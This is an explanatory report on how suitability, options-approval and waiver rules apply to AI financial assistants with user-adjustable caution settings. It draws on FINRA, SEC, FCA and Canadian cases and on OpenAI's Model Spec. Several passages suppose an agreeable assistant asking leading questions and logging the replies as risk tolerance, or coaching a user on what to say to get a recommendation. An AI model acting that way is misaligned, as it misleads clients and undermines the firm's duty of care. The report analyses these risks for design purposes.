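Longer forms also have drawbacks. Respondents told ESMA that some clients find questions about income and assets intrusive, and consumer groups reported that investors often do not understand why firms need so much detail. People who switch off an AI assistant's follow-up questions may do so for the same reasons. Briefly explaining why the assistant is asking might work better than letting users turn the questions off.

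### From a form to a conversation

Regulators have said little so far about how a firm should build a client profile through open conversation. The law firm Cadwalader reports that the SEC's Brian Daly listed how to supervise an AI model among the questions regulators may face. Much of the older guidance still applies, because it concerns what a firm needs to know about a client, however the firm learns it.

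Conversation should in some ways make conflicting answers easier to catch. A form can flag only the conflicts its designers anticipated, while a language model may detect that a client's plan to invest her emergency savings conflicts with the possible layoff she mentioned last week. This works only if the firm's system keeps such facts and uses them. The SEC's staff warned robo-advisers not to imply that they consider extra information from clients if they do not. If a client talks to a chat assistant but the portfolio program uses only her original form, she may reasonably but wrongly assume that her portfolio reflects the possible layoff.

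ESMA's preference for facts over self-assessment applies to response settings, because a client who chooses "aggressive" from a menu is assessing herself. The assistant could respond by asking how many dollars she could afford to lose. The firm could also record when she changes the setting. If she switches to "aggressive" and five minutes later asks about a fund that invests with borrowed money, someone should probably review the change.

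Assistants that remember past conversations need an additional safeguard. ESMA lets firms use a client's trading history with the firm to fill in answers only if the information is objective and reliable and the client can correct it. It also tells firms not to predict a client's experience from assumptions. For example, an assistant should not record that a client understands options just because she once asked what an option was.

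Other parts of the guidance assume fixed questions. A form can refuse to continue until the client has answered everything, and ESMA says that clients should generally not be able to skip questions, particularly about their finances. A conversation has no built-in point at which every question must be answered, so an assistant may recommend a fund before debts have come up. A firm could prevent this by keeping a checklist in the background and blocking recommendations until it is complete. A client who turned off follow-up questions could still get explanations, but no recommendation until she supplied the missing facts.

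A language model's wording is harder to control than a form's. A firm can test a form and then show everyone the same questions, but a language model phrases its questions differently each time. ESMA warns that even a questionnaire's layout can steer people toward particular answers. An assistant set to be agreeable might ask, "You could ride out a dip, couldn't you?" and record the client's "yes" as evidence of risk tolerance.

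Firms also can't test a conversational assistant as completely as a questionnaire. ESMA expects firms to document how their algorithms work, with decision trees where relevant, to test them and to keep records of changes. A form with five questions and four answers to each can produce 1,024 client profiles, and a firm could check the recommended portfolio for every one. With an assistant, the firm can only test a sample of conversations, and three settings that users can turn on or off would create eight versions to sample.

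The staff's remedy for client-chosen portfolios needs the most adjustment for AI assistants. A slider changes one portfolio, and the warning can appear on the same screen. But a standing instruction can affect every later answer, including advice about an account the client opens a year later. The firm would therefore need to warn her when she gives the instruction and again whenever it leads her toward a portfolio the firm would not otherwise have recommended. The firm would still have to make sure its own recommendation suited her.

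## Robinhood and Webull: customers who changed their answers until they were approved

FINRA fined the trading apps Robinhood and Webull, whose software relied on a customer's latest answers and ignored earlier ones. The software decided which customers could trade options rather than giving them advice, and customers it rejected could change their answers and try again. An AI assistant has the same flaw if it starts treating a user as an aggressive investor as soon as she asks.

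### Why a broker has to approve options customers

An option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something, typically 100 shares of a company, at a fixed price until a set date. A buyer can lose everything she paid within days, and a seller can lose much more than she received. To limit that loss, some customers trade spreads, selling one option and buying another on the same shares.

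The protection has gaps that a beginner may not expect. Suppose a customer sells an option that obliges her to buy 100 shares at $50 if its holder chooses, and buys another that lets her sell 100 shares at $45. She collects $150 for the pair, so she expects to lose at most $350. If the shares are at $47 when the options expire, she has to pay $5,000 for shares worth $4,700, and the option she bought is worthless. If the shares then open at $40 on Monday, she has lost $850. She may also owe her broker money if her account held less than $5,000.

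Customers who make their own decisions can generally trade what they like, but options are an exception because of such risks. FINRA Rule 2360 requires a broker to approve or reject each customer for options trading before accepting an options order. During a surge in new accounts, FINRA reminded firms in *Regulatory Notice 21-15* that the rule applies whether or not the broker recommends anything. The broker must try to learn the customer's age, finances, objectives, knowledge and experience. A qualified supervisor then decides whether to approve the customer, and for which types of options.

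The rule also requires the broker to consider the customer's answers together with the other information available to the firm. A retired FINRA text, *IM-2860-2. Diligence in Opening Options Accounts*, already required this in almost the same words. A much weaker safeguard requires the broker to send the customer her background and financial information to check, normally within 15 days of approval, but her silence counts as confirmation. This may catch a typing error, but a customer who exaggerated on purpose has no reason to reply.

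### Robinhood's approval bots

Robinhood began offering options in December 2017. Its qualified supervisors were supposed to approve the accounts, but FINRA found that the firm relied on algorithms it called "option account approval bots", with only limited oversight from those supervisors.

The Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Consent Order*, which settled a later state case against Robinhood, describes the approval process. The software considered the applicant's account equity, employment, income, liquid net worth, risk tolerance, investment experience and objective, and gave an answer almost instantly. No designated supervisor or other employee helped verify what applicants reported. Robinhood approved about 10,772 customers in Tennessee for options between October 2019 and March 2020.

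According to FINRA's 2021 settlement with Robinhood, the software evaluated only the answers in a customer's latest application. Customers could reapply immediately after a rejection. Until February 2021, the firm also told them which answers had disqualified them and prompted them to "update" those answers.

One 20-year-old customer reapplied three minutes after he was rejected, reporting a higher risk tolerance and claiming to have investment experience. The software approved him thirteen seconds later.

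The customer may have filled in the first form carelessly and then corrected an honest mistake. But he could not have gained any experience in three minutes, and he was not asked why his answers had changed. Jack Stein, the broker, added "spec" to his client's form himself, whereas Robinhood's customers edited their own forms after the app pointed them to the answers that were preventing their approval.

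FINRA found that the bots often approved customers based on inconsistent or illogical information. Thousands of those customers either didn't meet the firm's own criteria or had accounts with red flags.

In April 2020, Robinhood began reviewing its approved options customers every month for inconsistent answers. In May 2021, it moved to weekly checks and downgraded accounts that did not meet its criteria. Such checks can shorten how long an unqualified customer has access to options, but an option can lose all its value in less than a week.

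### What the $70 million was for

FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution, together the largest financial penalty FINRA had ever imposed. Much of the case was about things other than automated approval, although commentators on that subject often cite the total. FINRA also found that Robinhood had given millions of customers false or misleading information, failed to supervise the technology behind its March 2020 outages, failed to report tens of thousands of complaints, and used an inadequate system for verifying customers' identities.

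FINRA's announcement does not divide the fine among these failings. More than $7 million in restitution went to customers who had lost money because of Robinhood's misstatements, and more than $5 million to customers affected by the outages. None of the restitution compensated customers for being wrongly approved for options.

Another of Robinhood's failings is relevant to response settings because it involved a control that customers could switch off. Robinhood misinformed some customers about whether they could trade on margin. One customer who had turned margin "off" took his own life in June 2020, after the app showed him an inaccurate negative cash balance. He left a note expressing confusion about how he could have used margin. If an AI adviser has a "cautious" setting that changes only its tone, a user may reasonably believe that it also makes the recommendations safer, and the firm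 offering the adviser should correct that impression before the user relies on it.

### Webull's repeat applicants

Webull, a rival app, started offering options in December 2019 and also used software to approve customers. FINRA's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent*, the settlement Webull signed in 2023, describes the same basic flaw. Until July 2021, the system did not compare a customer's latest questionnaire with anything the customer had said before, including in applications the firm had rejected.

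Webull required three years of options trading experience before a customer could trade spreads. Customers had to be at least 18 to open a brokerage account, so FINRA reasoned that nobody under 21 could qualify. Webull approved more than 2,500 of them anyway. The settlement gives the dates for several repeat applicants:

| Customer | Applications that Webull rejected | Application that Webull approved |
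|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 | On his birthday, claiming 1–2 years of options experience | Two days later, claiming more than 5 years |
| Aged 19 | Five between June 4 and June 10, 2021, each claiming 1–2 years | Immediately after the fifth rejection, claiming more than 5 years |
| Age not given | Two on April 23, 2021, claiming none, and one the next day, claiming 1–2 years | April 26, claiming more than 5 years |

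The 18-year-old's first application should already have raised a question because, by FINRA's reasoning, someone who turned 18 that day could not have one or two years of options experience either. Webull rejected him for having too little experience, when the real problem was that his answer could not be true. He then gave an even less plausible answer that was above the threshold.

A separate programming error, which lasted almost a year, led Webull to approve more than 9,000 accounts for basic options even though the customers had said they had no investment experience. Those customers had told the truth, and their answers should have disqualified them under the firm's own criteria.

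Human reviewers checked too few accounts to help much. Webull's supervisors reviewed fewer than 100 accounts a month, even when the firm was approving tens or hundreds of thousands. In May 2021 Webull added a tool that reviewed past approvals, but used it only to confirm that the system was working as intended, so these reviews could not reveal that the design itself was wrong.

From August 2021, Webull limited how often customers could apply and stopped them from substantially increasing their claimed experience within a given period. It also verified customers under 25 more thoroughly.

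Webull's $3 million fine also covers its handling of complaints. The firm reported 69 written complaints to FINRA for 2020, a year in which customers sent it more than 500,000 written messages. FINRA ordered no restitution when it announced the settlement. The approvals may have caused only modest harm, because few of the wrongly approved customers traded options at levels for which they were ineligible.

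### Brokers that did compare, or had people to do it

In August 2021, two months after the Robinhood settlement, FINRA began a review of how a range of brokers approved options accounts. FINRA (2022) asked firms whether they compared rejected applications with resubmitted ones, whether they made customers wait before reapplying, and whether a person looked at later applications. It also gave examples of answers that should prompt a closer look, such as a 20-year-old student reporting a $300,000 income. FINRA said these questions created no new requirements. The review ended in August 2025 after producing four enforcement actions, including those against Webull, TD Ameritrade and Interactive Brokers.

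TD Ameritrade's software did compare new applications with earlier ones, but only with those the firm had approved in the previous 60 days. It did not check rejected applications, which customers have the most reason to rewrite. FINRA (2024) found that the firm had approved more than 1,288 customers for a level that required three years of options experience, although each had said within the previous six months that they had less than one year. More than 496 of them now claimed over six years. FINRA fined the firm $600,000.

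Interactive Brokers kept every version of a customer's profile but never compared them, according to FINRA (2025), which fined it $650,000. Customers could edit their profiles as often as they liked. At first, the firm's error message showed ineligible customers the criteria. Later it sometimes showed only the category they had failed, which still narrowed down what to change. The firm also kept no record of rejections, so a supervisor could not have looked up which customers had been rejected and then approved.

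Fidelity's human reviewers missed the same pattern. Its software screened online applications, and a supervisor then approved or rejected them. But FX News Group's *FINRA fines Fidelity Brokerage for flaws in approving customers to trade options* reports that the firm did not require the supervisor to consider whether a customer had applied before. FINRA fined Fidelity $900,000.

The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Administrative Complaint* against Fidelity alleges that the firm expected reviewers to process about 300 electronic applications an hour, or one every 12 seconds, about as long as Robinhood's software took to process the 20-year-old's application. According to the complaint, the reviewers could open every earlier application but never did. They allegedly missed a customer who changed their occupation from "Scientist" to "CEO" less than a day after a rejection, and an account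 with 11 applications in a week. Fidelity's written policy had since 2016 required reviewers to watch for customers who kept reapplying with better figures, but the state alleged that the firm never enforced it or told key reviewers about it. Massachusetts fined Fidelity $750,000, according to InvestmentNews' *Massachusetts, Finra fine Fidelity $1.65 million, alleging lax standards for options trading*.

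Having a reviewer approve each change to an AI assistant's risk setting would therefore achieve little if the reviewer saw only the new setting. The reviewer needs to see the customer's old and new answers together and have enough time to ask about the difference.

### How much of this applies to advice

The options findings against Robinhood and Webull concerned customers who made their own investment decisions. FINRA faulted the firms for approving customers to trade options without vetting them properly. It did not find that either firm had recommended an unsuitable option. An AI assistant that recommends a fund is doing something different, and would be subject to Regulation Best Interest or an adviser's fiduciary duty.

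The approval requirement also applies only to certain products. If the 61-year-old in the earlier examples wants to put 90% of her savings into ordinary stock funds through a trading app, Rule 2360 does not require anyone to approve her first.

The cases are also weaker authority than *Stein*, in which the SEC heard the broker's arguments and rejected them in a reasoned opinion. Robinhood and Webull settled without admitting or denying FINRA's findings, so nobody tested those findings at a hearing. Another firm could still dispute FINRA's view of what due diligence requires.

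The analogy is closer than these differences suggest, because FINRA calls the approval standard comparable to suitability in *Regulatory Notice 21-15*. The notice also cites the 1978 SEC study behind the modern options rules, which described account approval as "determining the suitability of options trading for a customer".

The duty to weigh an answer against other information the firm holds carries over to advice. Brokers that make recommendations already have that duty, and the SEC's staff gave robo-advisers similar guidance about inconsistent answers. If a broker has to compare a customer's answers before merely letting him trade, it is hard to see why it could skip the comparison before telling him what to buy.

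These brokers could have noticed the contradictory answers without investigating their customers. The answers were in the brokers' own files, sometimes only minutes apart, and comparing two database entries takes almost no effort. This weakens the objection that the customers lied and a firm should not have to investigate them, though the SEC accepts a version of that argument from advisers who have made a reasonable inquiry.

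With an AI assistant, those files may include months of conversation. Suppose the 61-year-old tells her broker's assistant in March that she could accept losing $24,000 in a year. In June she asks about a fund that invests with borrowed money, and the assistant replies that the fund is too risky for her profile. "Then make me aggressive," she says. An assistant built like Robinhood's bots would change the profile and recommend the fund. An assistant designed with these cases in mind would keep both answers and ask what had changed since March. If she has inherited $100,000, the firm has a new fact about her capacity to bear losses. If she just wants the fund, her withdrawals still start at 64 and the recommendation is no more suitable than before.

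### Refusals that teach the right answer

Robinhood's prompts show why an assistant should be careful about how it explains a refusal. If it says "I can't recommend this because your risk tolerance is set to moderate," the explanation is honest, but the user learns exactly which setting to change. Conversation adds to the risk because she can ask what she would have to say to get the recommendation, and an assistant tuned to be agreeable may well tell her.

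Hiding the reason for a refusal also makes it harder for a customer who ticked the wrong box to find the mistake, and people are entitled to some explanation when a firm turns them down. It is probably best to explain the refusal by the customer's circumstances. For example, the firm could tell her, "You'll need $20,000 from this account in three years, and this fund could lose half its value by then." This gives her a risk to consider, and she cannot make it untrue by changing a menu setting. If the date is wrong, she can correct it, and the firm can ask a follow-up question before relying on the correction.

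Limits on reapplying are a cruder tool. After Massachusetts began investigating, Fidelity barred customers from applying online if they had already submitted two applications in the previous 60 days. As the state pointed out, this still allowed two in a row, and it did not limit paper applications. A waiting period slows down someone acting on impulse but doesn't make his next answer more accurate. A firm with an AI assistant could let changes to the assistant's tone take effect immediately but hold changes to the client's risk profile until a person or an automated check had compared them with the client's earlier answers.

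Webull's limit on sudden jumps in claimed experience comes closer to addressing the problem, because no one gains years of experience in a few days. A program can reject "more than 5 years" from someone who answered "none" a few days earlier. Risk tolerance is harder to check, because a person can honestly change her mind about risk in an afternoon, perhaps after reading about a market crash. Comparing her answers won't show whether she means the new one, so the firm would have to ask her.

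## Can a client take over responsibility? Waivers and rejected advice

Suppose the firm does ask, and the 61-year-old replies that she has thought it over, wants 90% of her savings in stocks and will blame nobody else if she loses money. She also asks the assistant to stop warning her. She may mean all of this, and many people would say that the responsibility is then hers.

In the United States, a client can narrow what an adviser does for her, but she can't waive the adviser's duty. In the United Kingdom and Canada, a firm may carry out an order it considers unsuitable, but it must first recommend an alternative and tell the client what is wrong with her plan.

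### What a US client can agree to, and what she can't waive

The SEC's 2019 interpretation of the fiduciary duty separates the scope of an adviser's service from the duty itself. The adviser and client may agree on the scope if the adviser makes full and fair disclosure and the client gives informed consent. For example, a client can agree that the adviser will check her portfolio only once a quarter. The adviser must explain what that means, including whether anyone will look at the account between checks if markets move sharply.

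A client, however sophisticated, can't give a general waiver of an adviser's fiduciary duty. The SEC gives three examples of contract terms that would be inconsistent with the Investment Advisers Act: a statement that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary, a blanket waiver of all conflicts of interest, and a waiver of any specific obligation under the Act. The SEC originally proposed to say that an adviser cannot "disclose or negotiate away" the duty. An American Bar Association subcommittee objected that this cast doubt on ordinary agreements about services, so the final version refers to general waivers and gives the examples.

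Section 215(a) of the Act supports this position by voiding any provision "binding any person to waive compliance" with the Act. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act gives brokers' customers the same protection that Section 215(a) gives advisers' clients.

A very narrow scope can look like a waiver. One test is whether the client has given the adviser a smaller job or asked for the same job done less carefully. Suppose the 61-year-old keeps $200,000 in the bank and hires a robo-adviser to invest the other $40,000 aggressively. If she lost the $40,000, the money in the bank would still cover ten years of withdrawals. The SEC evaluates advice in the context of the portfolio the adviser manages and the client's objectives, so an aggressive portfolio could well be in her best interest.

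If she hands over all $240,000 but tells the firm to ignore the withdrawals that start at 64, she is much closer to waiving a specific obligation, because the firm's job is no smaller than before.

Even the $40,000 arrangement could go wrong if she repeated it. If she lost the first $40,000, set aside another $40,000 and lost that too, she would have eight years of withdrawals left. An adviser who knew about the first loss should consider it when assessing the second account.

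Her "skip warnings" setting can be read as either kind of agreement. She can probably agree to shorter answers, or to seeing a general reminder about market risk once instead of every day, but she can't agree to let the firm withhold material facts, because it must disclose them. The setting also doesn't make a 90% stock portfolio any more suitable for her.

### Contract terms that misled clients

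Some advisers have tried to limit their liability through contract terms called hedge clauses. The SEC sees "few (if any)" circumstances in which a firm may use one with a retail client if it is worded to remove rights that the client cannot legally waive. A court would not enforce such a waiver, but a client who has lost money may read the clause, conclude that she has no case and never complain.

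The SEC's *In the Matter of Comprehensive Capital Management, Inc* (2022) shows that adding an exception to a liability waiver may do little to help a firm. The firm managed about $63 million, mostly or entirely for retail investors. Its contract required clients to hold it "forever harmless from all claims" over the acts of a long list of brokers, contractors and salespeople. The contract also included a savings clause, under which nothing in the contract waived any rights under federal securities law.

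The SEC still found the hedge clause misleading. The firm had no procedure for judging whether a client knew enough law to understand the savings clause, and there was no evidence that it had explained the clause to clients in meetings. In May 2019, the firm told SEC examiners that it would not enforce the hedge clause, but it did not tell its clients. Its compliance manual stated that its contracts contained no hedge clauses.

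About a month later, the firm began using a new version, under which it would be liable "only" for its own gross negligence or willful misconduct. The SEC found this misleading too, because it misstated the law. An adviser can violate the Act through ordinary negligence.

Comprehensive Capital agreed to pay a $300,000 penalty and about $75,700 in repayments and interest, according to the SEC (2022). These sums also cover misleading statements about fees and poor record-keeping, and the case was the SEC's third against the firm since 2013, so it is unclear how much a firm would pay for a hedge clause alone.

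ClearPath, a California adviser with about $147 million under management, used somewhat milder terms. One of its contracts excused "any action or inaction" taken in good faith, with exceptions for gross negligence, willful misconduct and breaches of applicable law. A client without legal training probably would not see that the last exception preserves a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, though a lawyer might. The SEC found that the language, read as a whole, could mislead retail clients into not using their rights (*In the Matter of ClearPath Capital Partners, LLC*, 2024). ClearPath paid a $65,000 penalty, which also covered late or missing audited accounts for its private funds.

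At least one of these cases involved an AI adviser. Global Predictions' platform recommended investment allocations through a chatbot, according to Latham & Watkins' *SEC Announces First Ever Enforcement Actions for AI Washing*. The SEC found an impermissible hedge clause in the firm's advisory contract. Weinstein reports that the firm paid $175,000, but the case was mainly about false claims in its marketing.

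The SEC has continued to bring such cases under Paul Atkins, though it has brought relatively few enforcement actions overall. In January 2026, two related firms called FamilyWealth agreed to pay $150,000 for four violations, including a misleading hedge clause, according to Akin Gump's *Hedge Clauses in Focus* (2026). The law firm notes that the SEC did not explain what wording would have been acceptable. All of these firms settled, so no court has tested the SEC's reading of their contracts.

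A response setting that only changes how an assistant talks is not a hedge clause, but the text next to it could be one. If the menu read, "By turning off warnings, you accept full responsibility for your investment decisions," a client whose adviser then recommended an unsuitable fund could easily believe that she had given up her claim. After *Comprehensive Capital*, a firm would be unwise to rely on adding "except where the law provides otherwise". It would be safer to write, "You will see fewer reminders. We are still responsible for the advice we give you."

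### The UK's insistent clients

UK firms have a recognized procedure for clients who reject their advice. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) defines an insistent client in *COBS 9.5A Additional guidance for firms with insistent clients* (2018) as one who has received a personal recommendation from the firm, has decided on a different transaction, and wants the firm to help carry it out. A firm therefore can't treat a client as insistent before giving advice. Its recommendation must still be suitable, so it can't fix bad advice by having the client reject it.

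If the firm goes ahead, the FCA expects it to tell the client four things, clearly enough for that client to understand them. Suppose a UK firm's assistant has recommended that the 61-year-old hold 40% in stocks, but she wants 90%. It could tell her the following, with the figures kept in dollars.

| What the firm should communicate | What it could tell her |
|---|---|
| It has not recommended this transaction | "We advised 40% in stocks. We do not recommend 90%." |
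| Why the transaction departs from its advice | "You would hold more than twice as much in stocks as we advised." |
| The risks of the transaction | "If stocks fell 40%, you would lose about $86,400. The rest would cover about 7.7 years of withdrawals." |
| Why it did not recommend the transaction | "You need $20,000 a year from age 64 and have nothing else to live on." |

The firm should then get her to acknowledge, in her own words where possible, that she requested the transaction against its advice. She might type, "You told me to stay at 40% because I'll need the money soon. I want 90% anyway." A client who can restate the disagreement has probably understood it, which a ticked box would not show. The firm should not let a language model write the acknowledgement for her to approve, however convincing the result, because the words would then be the firm's.

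Finally, the firm should keep a record of the advice, the process, its communications with her and the acknowledgement.

Her "skip warnings" setting conflicts with this procedure. Three of the four messages explain either the risks or the firm's objections, so an assistant that left them out would not be following the guidance. The firm could instead treat the setting as a request to be brief, since the table takes less than a minute to read.

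The UK procedure has an advantage over the American rule for brokers. Under the American rule, a client who has firmly decided to speculate may get no help choosing among speculative shares. The FCA allows a further personal recommendation about the transaction an insistent client proposes. If the 61-year-old asked which stock funds to use for her 90%, the assistant could advise her, as long as it made clear that the new advice was separate from its original advice and did not change it.

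Firms can misuse the procedure, though. Reichman reports in *Insistent clients* that Rory Percival, then a technical specialist at the FCA, had seen advisers who appeared to treat clients as insistent to sidestep the suitability rules. Others handled the same client partly as insistent and partly as advised. Software would make such misuse easier, because an assistant could take thousands of users through the steps every day. If a large share of them rejected its advice, the firm should suspect that the advice or the conversation was leading them to reject it.

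A well-kept file also does not guarantee that the firm will win a later dispute. Clients can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which takes the FCA's rules and guidance into account but decides independently what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances, according to the FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice*. If the 61-year-old complained, an ombudsman would probably examine the conversation that came before she typed her acknowledgement. A log showing that she had switched off warnings a month earlier might hurt the firm more than it helped, if it suggested she had never seen the $86,400 figure.

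The joint statement applies to limited-scope and ongoing advice given after new FCA rules take effect in June 2027. Those rules, set out in the FCA's *PS26/27* (2026), are meant to make it easier for firms to offer narrower advice. A UK client, like a US client, can therefore ask for a smaller service. The ombudsman would generally not consider a firm to be treating her unfairly if it explains the limits clearly and follows the FCA's rules.

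The statement also supports a modest version of "skip warnings". In the written report that explains why its advice is suitable, a firm may rely on risk warnings it has already given clearly instead of repeating them, as long as the client can still understand the communication as a whole. An assistant that had explained stock market losses to the 61-year-old in March would not necessarily have to repeat the explanation in April, though this would not excuse it from giving the first one.

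### Canada's rule on unsuitable instructions

Canada deals with the same situation in a binding rule. National Instrument 31-103, which the country's provincial and territorial securities regulators share, sets out how registered firms must treat their clients. Since the end of 2021, it has required a firm to determine that an investment action is suitable and puts the client's interest first before taking the action for a client, even if the client thought of it herself. If a client gives an instruction that the firm reasonably considers unsuitable, the firm must not carry it out until it has done three things:

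- told the client why it considers the action unsuitable
- recommended an alternative that is suitable
- received a recorded confirmation that the client wants to proceed anyway

So a Canadian firm that offers advice has to check orders that a US broker could usually just carry out. Canadian discount brokers, which carry out orders without giving recommendations, are exempt. The 61-year-old could therefore still buy her stock funds through one without this conversation.

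Suppose the client stays with a firm that gives advice, turns off warnings in January, and in June tells the assistant to move her to 90% stocks. The firm can't apply the setting to that order, because the rule first requires it to warn her. It also can't treat the January setting as her confirmation, because she has to confirm that she wants to proceed despite the firm's view of this particular action, and the firm had not formed that view in January. The rule doesn't require her to confirm in her own words, so a recorded "yes" could be enough in Canada, whereas the FCA would prefer a sentence or two from her.

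Her other request, "treat me as aggressive", is more dangerous in both countries. It isn't an order to buy anything, so it triggers neither procedure. But if the assistant accepted the label as a fact about her, it might conclude that 90% in stocks was suitable. In Canada, the firm would then see no unsuitable instruction to question. In the UK, the assistant might recommend 90% itself, leaving her no advice to reject. She would never get the explanation these procedures are meant to provide, and the firm would be responsible for an unsuitable recommendation.

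### Can she reject advice before hearing it?

A response setting is usually a standing preference, and users often choose it before the assistant has recommended anything. A user can't be an insistent client at that point under the UK definition. But one country's guidance doesn't settle whether an advance choice could ever count as an informed rejection of advice.

Suppose the 61-year-old had traded shares professionally for 20 years. She has lived through several crashes, knows what a 40% fall would do to her savings and has seen the standard warnings hundreds of times. She might reasonably say that she would learn nothing from another warning, and that having to click through it could make her stop reading warnings altogether.

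She could also point out that the law accepts advance consent in some cases. The SEC quotes the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law on people who act for others, which contrasts a sweeping release with consent to specific transactions or "to specified types of conduct". A client who can consent to a type of conduct need not approve each instance. Investment funds do something similar when they give an adviser a mandate to act within limits set in advance.

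A preference set in advance may even be more considered than one confirmed on the spot. Someone who decides without time pressure that she wants 90% in stocks, and writes down why, has arguably thought harder than someone who confirms an order when the assistant prompts her during a market rally.

The argument against starts from the fact that, although she knows a lot about markets, she can't know when she chooses the setting what the assistant will recommend, which facts it will rely on or what it would have warned her about. The Restatement gives a similar reason for distrusting broad releases: the client may not foresee the risks she is accepting. Specific consent gives her what it calls a "focused opportunity" to assess them.

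The word "aggressive" illustrates the problem because it covers very different investments. Suppose the client means ordinary stock funds, but months later the assistant suggests replacing them with a fund that uses borrowing or derivatives to double the market's daily movements. If stocks fell 40%, such a fund might lose about 80%, although the exact loss would depend on how the fall unfolded, because the fund resets daily.

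| 90% of her savings ($216,000) held in | Loss if stocks fall 40% | Savings left | Years of withdrawals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stock funds | $86,400 | $153,600 | about 7.7 |
| A fund that doubles daily movements | about $172,800 | about $67,200 | about 3.4 |

The same setting would apply to both rows, and it is hard to believe that a client who chose it once made an informed decision about the second row. The SEC says such funds may not be in a retail client's best interest unless she has a specific short-term trading purpose, and that even then they would need daily monitoring.

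Experience doesn't help much with this, because her knowledge of markets doesn't replace what the firm has learned about her. A former trader may know exactly how a leveraged fund works and still have forgotten that the account has to pay her bills from age 64. She may also overestimate her experience, and people who do that are presumably among the most inclined to turn warnings off.

An experienced user has a convincing case for not seeing the same warning repeatedly. Once she has understood it and gone ahead, showing it to her every week adds little. Her case for skipping the first warning about a new recommendation is much weaker, because she would be giving up information she has never seen. A standing preference set before any advice exists should therefore probably not count as an informed rejection, even from an expert. But a rejection that was informed when she made it could reasonably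 last for a while.

A UK or Canadian firm could build an assistant that ignores the 61-year-old's "skip warnings" instruction the first time she asks for 90% in stocks, and takes her through the local procedure. It would then record that she had agreed to hold up to 90% in ordinary stock funds, with a possible loss of about $86,400. She could add $200 a month on the same terms without a new confirmation only if her instruction had clearly covered those purchases, which is easier to argue under the FCA's guidance than under the Canadian rule. The assistant would warn her again if she asked about a leveraged fund or mentioned a large medical bill. It should probably also raise the subject after a year, when her first withdrawal would be only two years away.

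A US firm could use the same record to decide which reminders to repeat, but it could not treat the record as permission to recommend the 90% portfolio. If the client mentioned the medical bill, an adviser still managing her portfolio would have to consider whether to change its advice, even if she had clearly rejected that advice the year before.

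## AI assistants that let users adjust caution, tone and agreement

The 61-year-old could give the same instructions to a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer has no licence to give financial advice. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, has no setting for caution or risk, but it lets users write standing instructions in their own words, which could include "skip warnings and treat me as aggressive".

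### What ChatGPT users can change

ChatGPT's menus mostly control style. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, users can set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists to More, Default or Less. Choosing less warmth should produce an equally complete answer in a more neutral tone. If the control works as described, a client who used it would get the same advice, so the setting would not affect any duty.

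Users can also pick a personality, such as Friendly, Candid, Efficient or Cynical. OpenAI says this doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. But some of the descriptions go beyond tone. Candid includes "clear callouts of risks, gaps, and trade-offs", and Friendly includes an occasional clarifying question. Efficient gives direct answers without extra words. If the 61-year-old switched from Candid to Efficient to save time, she might lose a warning or a question she didn't mean to turn off.

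She would enter her own wording in a separate box. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, users can enter anything they want ChatGPT to consider, and the text applies immediately to all chats. The feature is available on every plan.

ChatGPT can also pick up preferences she never entered in settings. Depending on her plan and region, its memory can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. This could help her if ChatGPT recalled her withdrawals when she asked about a fund months later. But it could also carry the word "aggressive" from a chat about $5,000 of holiday money into one about her retirement. Memory does not keep every detail, so she can't count on it to retain the withdrawals.

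Developers sometimes change an assistant's caution for all users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to one ChatGPT model that reduced "unnecessary" caveats. They also report that in January 2026 OpenAI unintentionally lowered the amount of reasoning provided by Extended, a setting that makes a model reason for longer before answering. OpenAI did not restore the earlier level until February 4. A log showing only that a user had chosen Extended would not have shown this change. A firm reconstructing old advice therefore needs to know which settings were on and what each one did at the time.

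### Which safeguards a user can override

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can change them. Instructions from developers, the businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models, rank third, followed by instructions from users. Users can override some defaults by explicitly asking, and can override the lowest-ranking defaults, called guidelines, with just a hint. For example, a user who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing.

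These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI has since revised the document at least twice, in December 2025 and August 2026, but mentions no change to the rule on financial advice in its summaries of those revisions.

That rule has developer-level authority, so a user alone can't remove it. Under it, the assistant should provide information without "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional", and add a short disclaimer. In OpenAI's example, a user asks whether to buy stock in a company called Acme, and OpenAI counts a bare refusal as a violation. A good answer declines to give direct advice, notes that broad index funds serve most people's goals better than individual stocks, and offers to explain the case for and against Acme.

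Asking clarifying questions and pointing out that a request may conflict with the user's long-term goals are both only guidelines. In one example, a user who is saving for a home asks for a resignation letter, and the assistant mentions the savings goal before drafting anything. A careful adviser would do much the same if the 61-year-old asked for 90% in stocks. But the 61-year-old could turn this behaviour off in ChatGPT by telling it to stop second-guessing her.

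A user can therefore remove the question more easily than the disclaimer, although the question matters far more to suitability. OpenAI's ranking makes sense if the assistant gives only general information, because general information requires no client profile and the disclaimer warns the user not to rely on it. The ranking makes less sense once an answer is specific enough for the user to take as a suggestion to act. The comment about index funds would not help the 61-year-old either, since she could build both the 40% and the 90% portfolio from broad index funds.

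A registered firm that builds its assistant on one of these models has a developer's authority, so it can lift the default against giving advice and stop clients from turning off the assistant's questions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells an AI maths tutor to give hints rather than solutions. The tutor should keep giving hints even if the student orders it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. In the same way, a brokerage could require its assistant to ask about withdrawals before recommending a portfolio, whatever the client's settings.

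Such a firm would have trouble arguing that a client's instruction left it no choice. It would also need to test whether the model follows the requirement in practice, because OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

### Five kinds of "less caution"

A single "caution" slider would make at least five changes at once, and these affect different duties. The table shows what the 61-year-old might ask of a registered firm's assistant.

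| Change | What she tells the assistant | What can change in the answer | Duty it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer warnings | "Skip the disclaimers." | A shorter explanation, often with the same recommendation | Disclosing material facts and explaining risks |
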